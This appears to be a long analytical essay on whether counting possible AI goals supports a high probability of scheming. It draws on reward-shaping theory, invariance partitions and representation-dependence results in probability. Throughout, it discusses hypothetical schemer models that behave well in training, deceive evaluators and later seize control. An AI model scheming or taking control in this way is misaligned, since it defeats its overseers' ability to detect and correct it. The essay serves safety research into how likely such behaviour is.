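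The calculation also requires the conditions to be independent, and in the addition example they aren't. To add correctly, a network has to get about 100 million further answers right, and counting each answer as a separate condition makes success look essentially impossible. But a network that learns the rule for addition meets all the conditions together. If an acceptable goal is like addition, twenty conditions might come down to two or three things to learn. If it is more like a phone book, where knowing one number doesn't help with the next, the conditions are separate and the small share is more worrying. People who expect misalignment tend to think human values are closer to the phone book, and the calculation relies on that view.

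A related objection in the post is that talking about "friendly goals" projects a complicated space of possible minds onto a simpler one. The projection may "radically distort proportions", much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa.

Even if every assumption holds, 2⁻ᵏ is only the share of goals that are acceptable, and schemers must meet conditions too, such as having a goal that extends beyond the episode. If non-schemers that do well in training must meet k conditions and schemers must meet j, the odds in favour of schemers are 2ᵏ⁻ʲ to 1. With k = 20 and j = 5, the odds are 32,768 to 1, and with j = 20 they are even. Byrnes accepts that most possible networks can't plan or deceive well, but he sets this aside because the question is about powerful systems, which we already assume have those abilities. That removes the conditions about ability from j but keeps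 those about the system's goals.

### How wrong does a goal have to be?

How far a goal can deviate and still count as aligned can change the count as much as how finely goals are divided. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places only slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea. The usual definitions treat any undesirable goal as misaligned, so they include this system, though hardly anyone would expect it to cause a catastrophe.

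Even when goals are divided up the same way, the number that count as aligned depends on how strict the standard is. Suppose a goal gives each of 20 things an importance from 0 to 9, and the right level for each is 5. There are 10²⁰ possible goals. If an aligned goal has to be exactly right, only one qualifies, and rating green tea at 6 is enough to disqualify a system. If each level can be off by one, about one goal in 29 billion qualifies. If each can be off by three, about one in 1,250 does. If the only requirement is that the importance of humans staying in control isn't 0 or 1, 80 percent of the goals qualify.

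Thorstad proposes two stronger notions of misalignment that would be bad enough to worry about. One is catastrophic underweighting, in which a system assigns significantly less disvalue than it should to some kinds of human disempowerment. The 80 percent figure corresponds roughly to avoiding this. The other is rapid swamping, in which a system values something else so much that achievable amounts of it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

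A system can be free of catastrophic underweighting and still be prone to rapid swamping. Suppose a system assigns minus one million to human disempowerment, as its designers do, and one thousandth to each paperclip. More than a billion paperclips would outweigh the disempowerment. In a second system, which is the same except that the total value of paperclips levels off at a thousand, no number of paperclips would outweigh it. A count that sorts goals by how much they weigh disempowerment could put both systems in the same cell.

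Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes produce goals that are wrong to some degree, but argues that the known examples are too mild to support the stronger notions. In one of them, a system rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. He also asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as literally as the machines in older thought experiments do. It is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, and no evidence about scheming, since a schemer would give the same answer.

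Another of Thorstad's examples affects the schemer side of the count. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the same way, a system that wants paperclips over all time may have a use for power and still not scheme to get it. Listing "paperclips" as one schemer goal assumes that the system has no such scruples.

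Suppose each of the twelve goals can come with or without each of Thorstad's three scruples, which makes eight versions of each goal. If scruples don't reduce reward for the three non-schemer goals, those goals have 24 versions that get high reward. If any one scruple is enough to prevent scheming, each of the nine all-time goals has only one schemer version, the one without scruples. The other 63 versions want paperclips or happiness in the long run but won't deceive anyone to get them. If they do the work they are given anyway, perhaps out of fairness, they are non-schemers that get high reward, and the schemer share is 9/96, or about 9 percent. If they ignore the coins and make paperclips, training eliminates them, and the share is 9/33, or about 27 percent.

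Both figures are far below 75 percent, but both depend on the assumption that a scruple is either present or absent. Thorstad says he might occasionally bend his own. The more a system could gain by scheming, the stronger a scruple has to be to prevent it, so a system with the same values might be honest when it has little prospect of power and scheme when it has a lot.

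## When are two goals the same goal?

A system that schemes when the prize is large and stays honest when it is small may have the same values in both cases. Whether we count one goal or two depends on our criterion for when goals are the same. That criterion determines how goals are divided up, because two goals belong in one group exactly when they meet it.

A criterion for when two goals are the same can divide goals into cells only if it is an equivalence relation: every goal is the same as itself, if A is the same as B then B is the same as A, and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C then A is the same as C. "Nearly the same" fails the last requirement. If a millimetre doesn't matter, an AI that wants 30-millimetre paperclips has the same goal as one that wants 31-millimetre paperclips, which has the same goal as one that wants 32-millimetre paperclips. After about three thousand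 such steps, an AI that wants three-metre paperclips is in the same cell too.

We can always divide up goals by choosing something that follows from a goal, such as what an agent with that goal would do, and counting two goals as the same if it comes out the same for both. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this division an invariance partition. They study how to infer what someone is aiming at from data such as behaviour or stated preferences, and each cell of the partition contains goals that no amount of that data would separate. If we can work out one thing from another, a division based on the first can never be finer than one based on the second. For example, dividing goals by what an agent does on Monday can never be finer than dividing them by what it does all week.

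### Five reward functions

We can write a goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of what happens. Here the function stands for what the model itself aims at, which may differ from the reward that developers use in training. Take five of them:

- coins collected on the episode
- twice the coins, plus five
- the coins, plus a bonus for getting closer to them that the model later has to give back
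- paperclips made after deployment
- staples made after deployment

Models with any of the first three goals collect coins because the coins count towards their goals. Models with the last two collect coins in training only to gain power later, so they are schemers.

| Two goals are the same if they share | Cells | Non-schemer to schemer cells |
|---|---|---|
| A formula | Each goal on its own | 3:2 |
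| A ranking of policies | The three coin goals; paperclips; staples | 1:2 |
| Behaviour until the system has secured control | The three coin goals; paperclips with staples | 1:1 |
| Behaviour in training | All five together | None |

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and a reward function ranks policies by the total reward they would bring.

The 3:2 ratio depends on which formulas we happened to list. Anyone could add "three times the coins, plus eight" and endless similar variants, or add doubled and shaped versions of paperclips and staples, which would make the ratio 3:6. Neither addition changes the 1:2 ratio in the second row, because every new formula falls into an existing cell. Merging formulas that rank policies the same way at least stops people from shifting the ratio by writing the same ranking in more ways.

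### Why the coin goals merge

Doubling every total and adding five doesn't change how the totals compare. If one policy brings three coins and another brings two, the new totals are 11 and 9, so the first is still better. Expected totals also compare the same way. A policy with an even chance of four coins or none has an expected total of two, the same as a policy that brings two coins for certain, and both expected totals become 9. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine rescaling.

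The five has to be a fixed addition to the episode's total. If the model instead got five at every step and could prolong the episode, each extra step would be worth more to it than two more coins. It would then have a different goal, because it would have a reason to keep the episode going.

The bonus in the third goal needs more explanation. Developers often want to reward a robot for progress towards a target as well as for reaching it, but a careless bonus can make the robot better off never reaching the target. Suppose a robot starts at a door that leads to a hall, and beyond the hall is a vault with one coin. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, a factor called the discount and written γ. If the robot gets one point each time it enters the hall, it can walk back and forth between door and hall for ever and collect 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. Going straight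 to the coin brings 1.9.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. When action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R is the original reward. Suppose the potentials are 2 at the door, 4 in the hall, 6 in the vault and 0 once the episode is over. A robot that walks from the door through the hall to the vault and then finishes gets bonuses of 1.6, 1.4 and −6. After discounting, they add up to 1.6 + 1.26 − 4.86 = −2. A robot that walks to the hall, comes back to the door and gives up gets 1.6, −2.2 and −2, and after discounting these also add up to −2.

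This happens on every route, because each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once. Only the starting place's potential is left, with a minus sign. Every policy that starts at the door loses the same two points, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and points out that the bonuses earned by going round in a circle need not add up to zero, contrary to a common explanation of it. The trip from door to hall and back earns −0.38, and with a potential of −50 everywhere, each step earns a bonus of 5. The robot still can't gain by circling in that case, because the discounted total is 50 whichever way it walks.

 

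Ng and colleagues also prove that rescaling and shaping are the only changes to the reward guaranteed not to alter which policy is best, unless one knows something more about the environment.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cautions that a method that infers rewards from behaviour may recover a shaped version of the true reward. If the environment then changes so that actions lead to different places, the two rewards can favour different behaviour. This can happen when the shaping bonus is attached to an action instead of a place. For example, if turning left used to lead to the hall, a reward that attaches the bonus to turning left still gives it after the corridor has been rebuilt and left leads somewhere else.

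### Criteria that fall in between

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats rescaling, constant shifts and shaping as separate sets of changes that can be combined freely. Each combination divides the five goals differently. If we allow rescaling and shifts but not shaping, "twice the coins, plus five" merges with the coins goal, and the shaped goal stays separate. If we allow only shaping, the shaped goal merges with the coins goal, and the doubled goal stays separate. Both choices give a ratio of 2:2.

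Doubling matters in practice because many AI models pick their outputs at random from a set of probabilities, so a better action is more likely than a worse one but not certain. In a standard model of such an agent, when it chooses between two actions, it picks the one worth one coin more 73 percent of the time. If coins count double, it picks that action 88 percent of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer can infer the scale of this kind of agent's rewards from its behaviour, but still can't detect shaping. By that criterion too, the ratio is 2:2.

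Coarser criteria can put schemers and non-schemers in the same cell. Suppose we group models only by how they rank three outcomes, and two models both rank a world full of paperclips first, continued honest work second and being shut down third. If the best outcome has a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, one model might value honest work at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Suppose scheming has an even chance of leading to the paperclip world or to shutdown. Scheming is then worth 0.5 to both models, so the first works honestly and the second schemes, even though they rank the outcomes in the same order.

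Preferences between gambles do distinguish these two models. Skalse and colleagues show that such preferences fix a reward function up to rescaling, the rewards for steps that can never occur, and shaping that gives every possible starting place the same potential. In the example above, a shaped robot loses two points if it starts at the door and four if it starts in the hall, so it would rather start at the door. No policy can act on this preference, because the robot doesn't choose where it starts. The shaped and plain goals therefore rank policies the same way, but they rank whole outcomes differently when the starting place is included.

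Two goals may also have the same best policy without ranking the other policies alike. If robots can carry only one object and a coin is always within reach, a robot that values only coins acts the same as one that values a gold cupcake half as much as a coin. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which changes to a reward keep the best policies the same in a given environment, and these include many more than rescaling and shaping. They also point out that practical training methods may not find the best policy. In that case the ranking of the other policies matters too, so two goals that share a best policy could produce different models.

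### Behaviour until the system has secured control

Paperclip and staple schemers both collect coins in training, wait for a good opportunity, and take control if they can. Their best policies differ only after that, when one builds paperclip factories and the other builds staple factories. If we compare goals by what they lead a model to do before that point, paperclips and staples count as one goal, and the ratio is 1:1.

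This matters because the large number in Carlsmith's argument comes from the variety of things a schemer might want. Wanting paperclips, staples or happiness would mainly change what the model did after taking control. Someone who wants to know whether the model will try to take control can count these as one goal.

A defender of the counting argument can reply that the variety of goals is still evidence. If people's wishes came from a random draw, and money helped with nearly all of them, we should expect most people to have some use for money. Likewise, if training draws from a wide range of goals, and power helps with nearly all of them, we should give the merged schemer cell a high probability. The reply is fair, but it relies on a claim about how training draws goals, and the truth of that claim doesn't depend on how finely we list them.

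The goals also don't merge as cleanly as they do in the table. An AI that wants steel staples has a reason to seize a steelworks first, and an AI that wants human happiness may refuse plans that would hurt people. Impatient models might act early, and cautious ones might never act. The more such differences there are, the more schemer cells this criterion gives. But these are all differences in how models would scheme, which someone could in principle observe before it was too late.

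### Behaviour in training

A model with any of the five goals collects coins in training, so if we compare the goals only by behaviour in training, they all fall into one cell. That cell contains both schemers and non-schemers, so the ratio is undefined.

Treating two goals as the same when they lead to the same behaviour in training is the criterion closest to what reward can act on, since models that behave the same way in training get the same reward. If training favours a schemer over a non-schemer that behaves the same way, or the reverse, it must do so for some other reason, such as how easily a network can come to have each goal.

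Skalse and colleagues work out precisely how much training behaviour leaves open about a model's goals. Suppose that in training a door opens onto a red room half the time and a blue room half the time. One model values each room at 1. Another values red at 0 and blue at 2, and a third values red at −98 and blue at 100. Opening the door is worth 1 on average to all three, so they behave alike. If the door always opens onto the red room after deployment, opening it is worth 1, 0 and −98 to them respectively.

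Their theorem generalises this. For any reward function, any rules for where actions lead in training, and any different rules for deployment, there is a second reward function that gives every action the same expected reward in training as the first. In deployment, it gives whatever expected rewards we choose to every action whose results have changed. The theorem requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as with the two rooms. It shows only that such reward functions exist, so it gives no probability that training would produce a strange one. It also covers models that misgeneralise without scheming.

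### Flies and black dots

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about evolution, which Belrose and Pope discuss in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Most small black dots in a frog's surroundings are flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Natural selection therefore can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this to be an objection to the theory of natural selection.

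Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that Fodor wrongly assumes the frog has an inner goal with perfectly precise content. On this view, real representations are fuzzy, and evolution only has to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet. Belrose and Pope say the same of SGD.

Two different frogs fit the story. The first can't distinguish a fly from a black pellet under any conditions. If it snaps at a pellet, we can say that it aimed at a fly and made a mistake, or that it aimed at a dot and succeeded, and nothing the frog ever does will favour one description. We lose nothing by treating these as one goal. The second frog can smell the difference but has never met a pellet. Its two possible goals lead to the same behaviour in the pond, but if an experimenter offers it both flies and pellets, one goal would lead it to ignore the pellets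 and the other to eat them.

Coins and paperclips are like the second frog's case, because a coin collector and a paperclip schemer behave alike in training but differently when they have a chance to take control. So Rosenberg's reply is persuasive about goals that would never lead to different behaviour, whether one takes goals or behaviour to be more basic. It doesn't remove the worry about goals that lead to different behaviour later, unless training already includes situations similar enough to the later ones. Belrose and Pope's standard covers all the situations a system is likely to meet, but a real opportunity to seize power is hard to include in training.

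### How precise is a goal?

Goals that share a short description can also differ. Someone who says "I want a coffee" would not be satisfied with a thimbleful, or with a cup that arrives next year. The report of the desire is true, but it leaves out much of what would satisfy the person, a gap the philosopher Delia Graff Fara wrote about. Likewise, "wants paperclips" could be true of an AI that wants usable stationery and of one that would be content with bent wires too small to see. Counting goal words therefore means counting reports, each of which may fit many desires.

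The opposite mistake is to separate goals by every detail of the outcomes they favour. Suppose a model picks up a coin from the floor but leaves an identical one in somebody's purse. The model seems inconsistent if we describe outcomes only by the number of coins it gets, but it has a consistent goal if we also describe whose coins they were. If we may always add detail, though, no behaviour is ever inconsistent, and every action of every model could reveal a new goal.

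The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting this with what he called the principle of individuation by justifiers. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Whose coin it was seems to count as such a difference, while whether it faced north or south does not.

The principle gives plausible answers for people because we share a rough sense of what is worth caring about. It's much harder to apply to the goals in the counting argument, where an AI could ultimately want almost anything, including staples over all time. If no ultimate preference is irrational, not even one for north-facing coins, the principle merges nothing. If we use human standards of what is worth wanting, paperclips and staples probably merge, but then we are judging the AI's goals by standards that, on this argument, it may not share.

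### Drawing a desire at random

How we describe outcomes also affects what it means to pick a goal at random. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines the claim, popularized by Nick Bostrom, that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Step 2 of the counting argument needs a claim like this. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks which choices those desires would probably support.

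He represents a desire as a function that assigns a number to each "world", or way things might turn out. A desire is randomly sampled if we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well, our uncertainty is symmetric around that expected value, and learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others. These conditions treat worlds evenly, so their implications depend a good deal on what counts as a world.

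One of Gallow's examples has Sia choose between keeping its desires and changing them. If Sia keeps them, it can then pick prize a or prize b. If it changes them, it will pick a. Suppose we distinguish worlds only by which prize Sia gets. Half of all random desires favour a, in which case Sia doesn't mind whether it changes. The other half favour b, in which case Sia keeps its desires. So Sia never has a reason to prefer the change.

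Now suppose the description of each world also includes whether Sia changed its desires, so that Sia can care about that too. There are then three possible outcomes: keep and get a, keep and get b, or change and get a. If their values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so Sia prefers to change in one third of cases. Gallow calls worlds described without this detail small worlds and worlds described with it grand worlds. Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right ones to use, because real agents can care about what they do as well as what they get.

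The grand-world description can be more or less detailed. If Sia can change its desires in the morning or in the afternoon, and might care which, there are two ways to change them and two ways to keep them, so the chance of keeping them falls from two thirds to one half. With eight possible times for the change, it falls to 20 percent. If we also divide the two ways of keeping them by time of day, the chance returns to two thirds. Gallow is right that the bias towards keeping one's desires appears in many simple cases, but its size depends on how evenly we split the options.

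Gallow's result about options also depends on how outcomes are divided up. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and must take exactly one. If all ten are separate worlds, Sia has a 90 percent probability of waiting on the first day, because nine of the ten prizes are still to come. If Sia sees no difference between the last nine, the probability is 50 percent. Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. In one of his games, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette, so random desires favour it.

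Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* also proves that, for any two plans, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. In the comments on a 2023 draft, one reader objects that this compares single plans when the question is about groups of them. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires may favour either plan equally often, yet nearly all the best plans could begin by improving technology. Comparing schemers by what they do before securing control likewise groups plans by how they begin. Replying to an earlier version of the example, Gallow said that power-seeking plans are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger.

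Predictability matters because he also shows that, if the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The spread of our uncertainty about how much Sia values an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. That square root is 1 for an act with one certain result and √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results.

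Suppose Sia has three acts to choose from, each with one certain outcome, and chooses each with probability one third. If we distinguish four equally likely ways the first act might turn out, the probability that Sia chooses it falls to about 28 percent. Splitting its outcome further lowers the probability towards 25 percent, the lowest that Gallow's results allow for one of three acts. If we split the outcomes of all three acts in the same way, each act's probability returns to one third.

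These results depend on the condition that how much Sia likes one world is no evidence of how much it likes another. Another reader of the draft rejects this condition because worlds that share features should get similar values. If the four ways the first act might turn out differ only in the weather, an agent that likes one will probably like the others. A third commenter suggests using a Gaussian process, a way of drawing random functions in which similar inputs tend to get similar values. If the values of the four versions in the three-act example have a correlation of 0.9, the first act's probability is 33 percent, almost what it was before we split the act.

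Gallow answers a related criticism by saying that he chose the most natural distribution he could think of, and asks critics which one they would use instead. To use a Gaussian process, someone has to specify how similar any two worlds are. Giving two worlds a correlation of 1 has the same effect as merging them, and a correlation of 0 has the same effect as keeping them fully separate, so a division is an extreme way of specifying similarity, using only 0 and 1. Paperclips and staples are similar as bits of bent wire and as office supplies, but they could be more or less similar as goals a trained network might acquire, depending on how networks work.

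## Can a rule for assigning probabilities ignore how goals are divided?

If some rule gave the same probability of scheming however we listed the goals, we wouldn't need to decide how similar paperclips and staples are. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, asked whether such a rule could exist. In their first example, we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. If "colourful" is a single proposition, which is either true or false, it gets a probability of 1/2. If "colourful" instead means red, blue or green, and each of these is a separate proposition, there are eight combinations of true and false. Only one of them has no colour, so the probability that the object is colourful rises to 7/8.

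Both answers come from the rule of maximum entropy. This rule picks the most even probability distribution that fits what we know. When we know nothing, it gives every possibility the same probability, as the principle of indifference does.

The example also applies to schemers. If "the model is a schemer" is a single proposition, its probability is 1/2. If it means that the model schemes for paperclips, for staples or for happiness, and a model can scheme for several things at once, the probability is 7/8. If a model can have only one goal, there are three ways to scheme and one way not to, so the probability is 3/4. With the nine schemer goals from the list of twelve, and several allowed at once, it is 511/512, or 99.8 percent. We know nothing about the model in any of these cases, and that implies only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

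### Rules and redescriptions

Halpern and Koller define an inference procedure broadly. It starts from a knowledge base, which is a set of statements about probabilities, such as "the probability that the model is a schemer is at least 20 percent". Usually many distributions fit the knowledge base. The procedure selects at least one of them, if any fit, and its conclusions are whatever holds for all the distributions it selects. Logical entailment is the most cautious procedure because it selects every distribution that fits, so in the example it gives a probability between 20 and 100 percent. Maximum entropy selects only the most even distribution, which gives 50 percent.

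A change of representation translates each event in one description of the possibilities into an event in another, preserving "or" and "not". Halpern and Koller call a translation faithful if one event implies another exactly when the first event's translation implies the second's. Translating "schemer" as "schemes for paperclips, staples or happiness" is faithful. If a model could want paperclips without wanting staples, translating both wants as "wants office supplies" is not faithful, because it adds the information that the two wants always go together.

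A procedure is representation independent if, for every faithful translation, it reaches a conclusion from a knowledge base exactly when it reaches the translated conclusion from the translated knowledge base. The theorems also assume that the procedure works on sets of possibilities of every finite size from two upwards, and that if it works on each of two sets, it works on their combinations.

### Why such a rule can't produce a number

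Suppose a representation-independent rule, given no information, assigns at least a 10 percent chance to a model being a schemer. Suppose also that a model has exactly one goal, and that we divide the possibilities into eleven schemer goals and a twelfth cell for all non-schemers. We can faithfully translate "schemer" as "schemes for paperclips" and "non-schemer" as "anything else", so the rule must also give paperclips at least 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to staples and the other nine goals, so the eleven goals have a total probability of at least 110 percent, which is impossible.

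This happens with any minimum above zero, because we can always list enough goals to push the total over 100 percent. A maximum below 100 percent fails too, because it implies a minimum above zero for non-schemers. Halpern and Koller sketch the argument with colours. If "colourful" has some probability strictly between 0 and 1, then by translation red, blue and green must each have that probability, and so must "red, blue or green".

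Their general theorem covers "objective" knowledge bases, which contain only statements that something is certain. For these, a representation-independent procedure is "essentially entailment": if it concludes that a probability lies strictly between two numbers, the knowledge base already entails that the probability lies between them, inclusive. The procedure can give an event a probability of 1 if the known facts guarantee it, and 0 if they rule it out. Otherwise, the most it can conclude is that the probability is above 0 and below 1.

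The premises of the strict counting argument are objective in this sense. They specify which goals are possible, that the model got high reward, and which goals high reward rules out. Unless those facts rule out every schemer or every non-schemer, a rule that ignores how we divide goals allows any probability of scheming between 0 and 1.

Knowing the ratio wouldn't help either. Halpern and Koller point out that "90 percent of birds fly" also counts as objective if it describes the proportion of flying birds in some population. Similarly, "90 percent of the goals compatible with high reward are schemer goals" gives no probability that a particular model has a schemer goal. This application is a little less secure, because stating proportions takes a richer logical language, and Halpern and Koller admit that in such languages some faithful translations don't look like reasonable redescriptions.

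The theorem doesn't cover premises about probabilities. Halpern and Koller give an odd example of a procedure that, when told an event has probability at least 1/4, concludes that its probability is at least 1/3, and otherwise adds nothing to what the premises entail. This procedure is representation independent, at least on finite sets of possibilities. Halpern and Koller had once claimed that any representation-independent procedure that also met a minimal requirement to ignore irrelevant information would conclude essentially only what the premises entail, whatever the premises were. They withdrew the claim because of examples like this.

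The version they did prove requires robustness. A procedure is robust if its conclusions about an old description never change when we add a statement that links it to a new description but has no logical consequences for the old one. The statement might be that a model is a schemer exactly when it wants one of nine listed things, or that the model runs in a data centre in Ohio. Robustness therefore covers both redescription and irrelevant information.

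The theorem says that a robust procedure is essentially entailment for every knowledge base, provided that it meets three conditions:

- It can handle any statement that a probability lies between two given numbers.
- If it can handle a knowledge base, it can still handle it after we add new vocabulary.
- If it can handle two knowledge bases separately, it can handle them together.

From "at least 20 percent", such a procedure can't get to "at least 21 percent".

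We might want a rule to treat whether a model schemes as independent of where its data centre is, unless given information to the contrary. Halpern and Koller show in a related theorem that no representation-independent procedure that meets the first condition can do this in general. So a rule that updates on facts in the standard way can't both be representation independent and always ignore irrelevant facts.

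Strong premises can still support strong conclusions. If experiments showed that training produces a non-schemer at most 5 percent of the time, it would follow from that alone that training produces a schemer at least 95 percent of the time, however we divided the schemers' goals.

### Allowing only some redescriptions

One response is to accept that the choice of description carries information. Halpern and Koller take this seriously but point out an awkward consequence. Suppose one agent senses temperature and motion, another senses colour and distance, and both can describe how far away a tree is. If their vocabularies affect their conclusions, they could disagree about the distance before either has observed anything, and they would have to change their minds if they swapped sensors. Two safety teams with different lists of possible AI goals could likewise disagree about a model's goals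 before either had looked at it.

As a compromise, Halpern and Koller propose requiring the same answer only under redescriptions that we consider reasonable. We might agree to replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green" but not "red" with "sparrow". The procedure starts with a set of prior distributions for each description. When new information arrives, it moves each prior to the closest distribution that fits. For a finite set of possibilities, they prove that such a procedure gives the same answers under a faithful translation exactly when the two sets of priors match. Two sets match when every distribution in either set has a partner in the other that gives the same probabilities to the events they share. If the priors match at the start, they still match after every update.

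A prior that gives schemers 30 percent matches any prior over a finer division of goals whose schemer cells add up to 30 percent. But we assumed that 30 percent at the start rather than getting it by counting. For our answer to hold under every faithful translation, we would have to include every prior that gives each possible event a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so we could again conclude only that the probability of scheming is above 0 and below 1.

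Halpern and Koller also show how to keep some independence by default. Suppose we describe a goal by what the model wants and how long it cares about it, and include every prior on which these two features are independent. The answers then stay the same if we split the list of things the model might want or the list of time spans, but not if we mix the two lists. This method doesn't give a probability of scheming, and its assumption of independence is doubtful for AI, since a model that wants its own survival may well be more likely to care about the distant future.

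Choosing the right class of redescriptions would require knowing how models acquire goals. Perhaps a network first develops a long-term focus and only then a specific goal. In that case, dividing the possible goals more finely shouldn't change the total probability of scheming. Or perhaps each possible goal is a separate route to a long-term focus. Then a longer list of goals does mean more ways for scheming to arise, and a rule that ignored how the goals were divided would be wrong.

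### What maximum entropy keeps and loses

The mathematician Jeff Paris formulated two of these requirements separately. Under language invariance, the answer shouldn't change when we add vocabulary that doesn't appear in the premises. Under atomicity, it shouldn't change when we replace a simple proposition with a compound one, such as "colourful" with "red, blue or green".

Maximum entropy is language invariant. If we add the proposition "the model runs in Ohio", the two possibilities, schemer and non-schemer, become four. Two of the four are schemers, so the probability of scheming is still 1/2. But maximum entropy fails atomicity, as Jaeger (2013) shows in *Measure Selection* with the example of life on Mars. If we know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9, maximum entropy gives 0.5. If we write "life on Mars" as "plant life or animal life on Mars", it gives 0.75.

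Halpern and Koller's theorem about matching priors explains the difference. Maximum entropy starts by giving every possibility equal probability. These starting probabilities agree before and after a redescription if it splits every possibility into the same number of parts. Adding the Ohio proposition does this, but dividing life on Mars into plants and animals doesn't.

Some rules fail even the easier test. One that Jaeger discusses is the centre-of-mass rule, which averages over all the distributions that fit the premises. If the premise is that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, this rule gives 0.75, while maximum entropy gives 0.6, the value closest to even. Jaeger finds 0.75 more sensible, because someone who reports that range has probably tossed the coin many times and got about 75 percent heads. But if our vocabulary also includes a proposition about whether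 the coin is a quarter, the centre-of-mass answer shifts to about 0.73, although we have learned nothing about quarters.

Paris proved that no rule that always returns a single distribution can satisfy atomicity. He and Alena Vencovská later argued that the requirement is unreasonable, because somebody's choice to use one proposition or two may be relevant information. For AI goals, whether that choice is informative depends on who made the list and why. An engineer who had seen networks develop separate wants for paperclips and staples would be passing on evidence by listing both, but a philosopher thinking up examples would not.

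Jaeger also describes a way to make a rule representation independent. The method finds the coarsest division in which we can still state the premises, applies the rule there, and leaves the probabilities of anything finer undecided. For life on Mars, it gives 50 percent under both descriptions. If all we know is that the probability of scheming is at most 90 percent, it gives scheming 50 percent however many kinds of schemer there are.

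This works only because the premise mentions schemers. With no premises, the coarsest division has one cell, and the probability of schemers could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Adding the premise that schemers are at most 99.9 percent probable makes the answer 50 percent. Now suppose our only premises are that scheming for paperclips is at most 90 percent probable and that scheming for staples is too. The coarsest division then has three cells, for paperclips, staples and everything else. Each gets one third, so schemers are at least two thirds probable. Although the answer no longer depends on how we list the goals, it depends on which goals our premises mention, even when those premises rule out very little.

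### Are the paradoxes a mistake about evidence?

Defenders of indifference reply that the rule is fine but people apply it to the wrong cases. The philosopher Roger White makes this argument in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*, using a factory that makes square plates with sides of up to 2 inches. If that is all we know, a side under 1 inch seems as likely as one over 1 inch. But the area can be anything up to 4 square inches, and it seems just as likely to be between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. A plate has a side under 1 inch exactly when its area is under 1 square inch, so the same plates get a probability of 1/2 by length and 1/4 by area.

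According to Novack's *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, White derives the contradiction without assigning any probabilities. White assumes that if A has as much support as B, and B as much as C, then A has as much as C. He also assumes that a claim has more support than another if it covers all the same possibilities plus some further open ones. If both judgments about the factory are right, an area between 1 and 2 has as much support as a side over 1 inch. But the second claim also covers areas between 2 and 4, so it must have more support. One of the judgments is therefore wrong, and the contradiction does not come from the principle of indifference, which applies only when support really is equal.

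White's argument also applies to goals. It shows that "non-schemer" can't have as much support as both "schemer" and "paperclip schemer", but it doesn't show which of the two comparisons is wrong.

Novack also defends the principle but objects that White gives up too much. If we know nothing about the factory, it is hard to see what could favour one answer over another. He keeps both judgments but denies that if a first answer is as well supported as a second, and the second as well supported as a third, the first must be as well supported as the third. A witness who glimpsed a getaway car may have no more reason to pick one of two colour swatches than the other, because they look the same. The same may be true of the second swatch and a third, and so on, until the last swatch plainly differs from the first.

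The analogy isn't perfect, because many small differences add up along the swatches, while the factory argument reaches a contradiction in a couple of steps. If A and B are equally probable, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too. Novack's defence therefore requires us to be neutral between two claims without giving them equal probabilities. He accepts this and says that to save the principle we must reject the demand that beliefs obey the laws of probability. The strict counting argument can't use this defence, because its conclusion is a probability.

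Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, goes further and argues that a probability can't represent complete ignorance. His strongest case is a mixture of wine and water in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water then has the same range, so we can't say that one description is more natural than the other. The same can happen with goals. Suppose a model cares about both the current episode and what happens later, and the ratio of its concern for later to its concern for the episode is between 1/2 and 2. The chance that it cares more about later is two thirds if we spread probability evenly over that ratio, but one third if we spread it evenly over the inverse ratio.

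Requiring symmetry would give an answer of one half in this case, because swapping the two ratios has to leave the answer unchanged. But Norton shows that symmetry requirements can also be impossible to satisfy together. If we know only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, we can redescribe it in many symmetrical ways, and no probability distribution stays the same under all of them.

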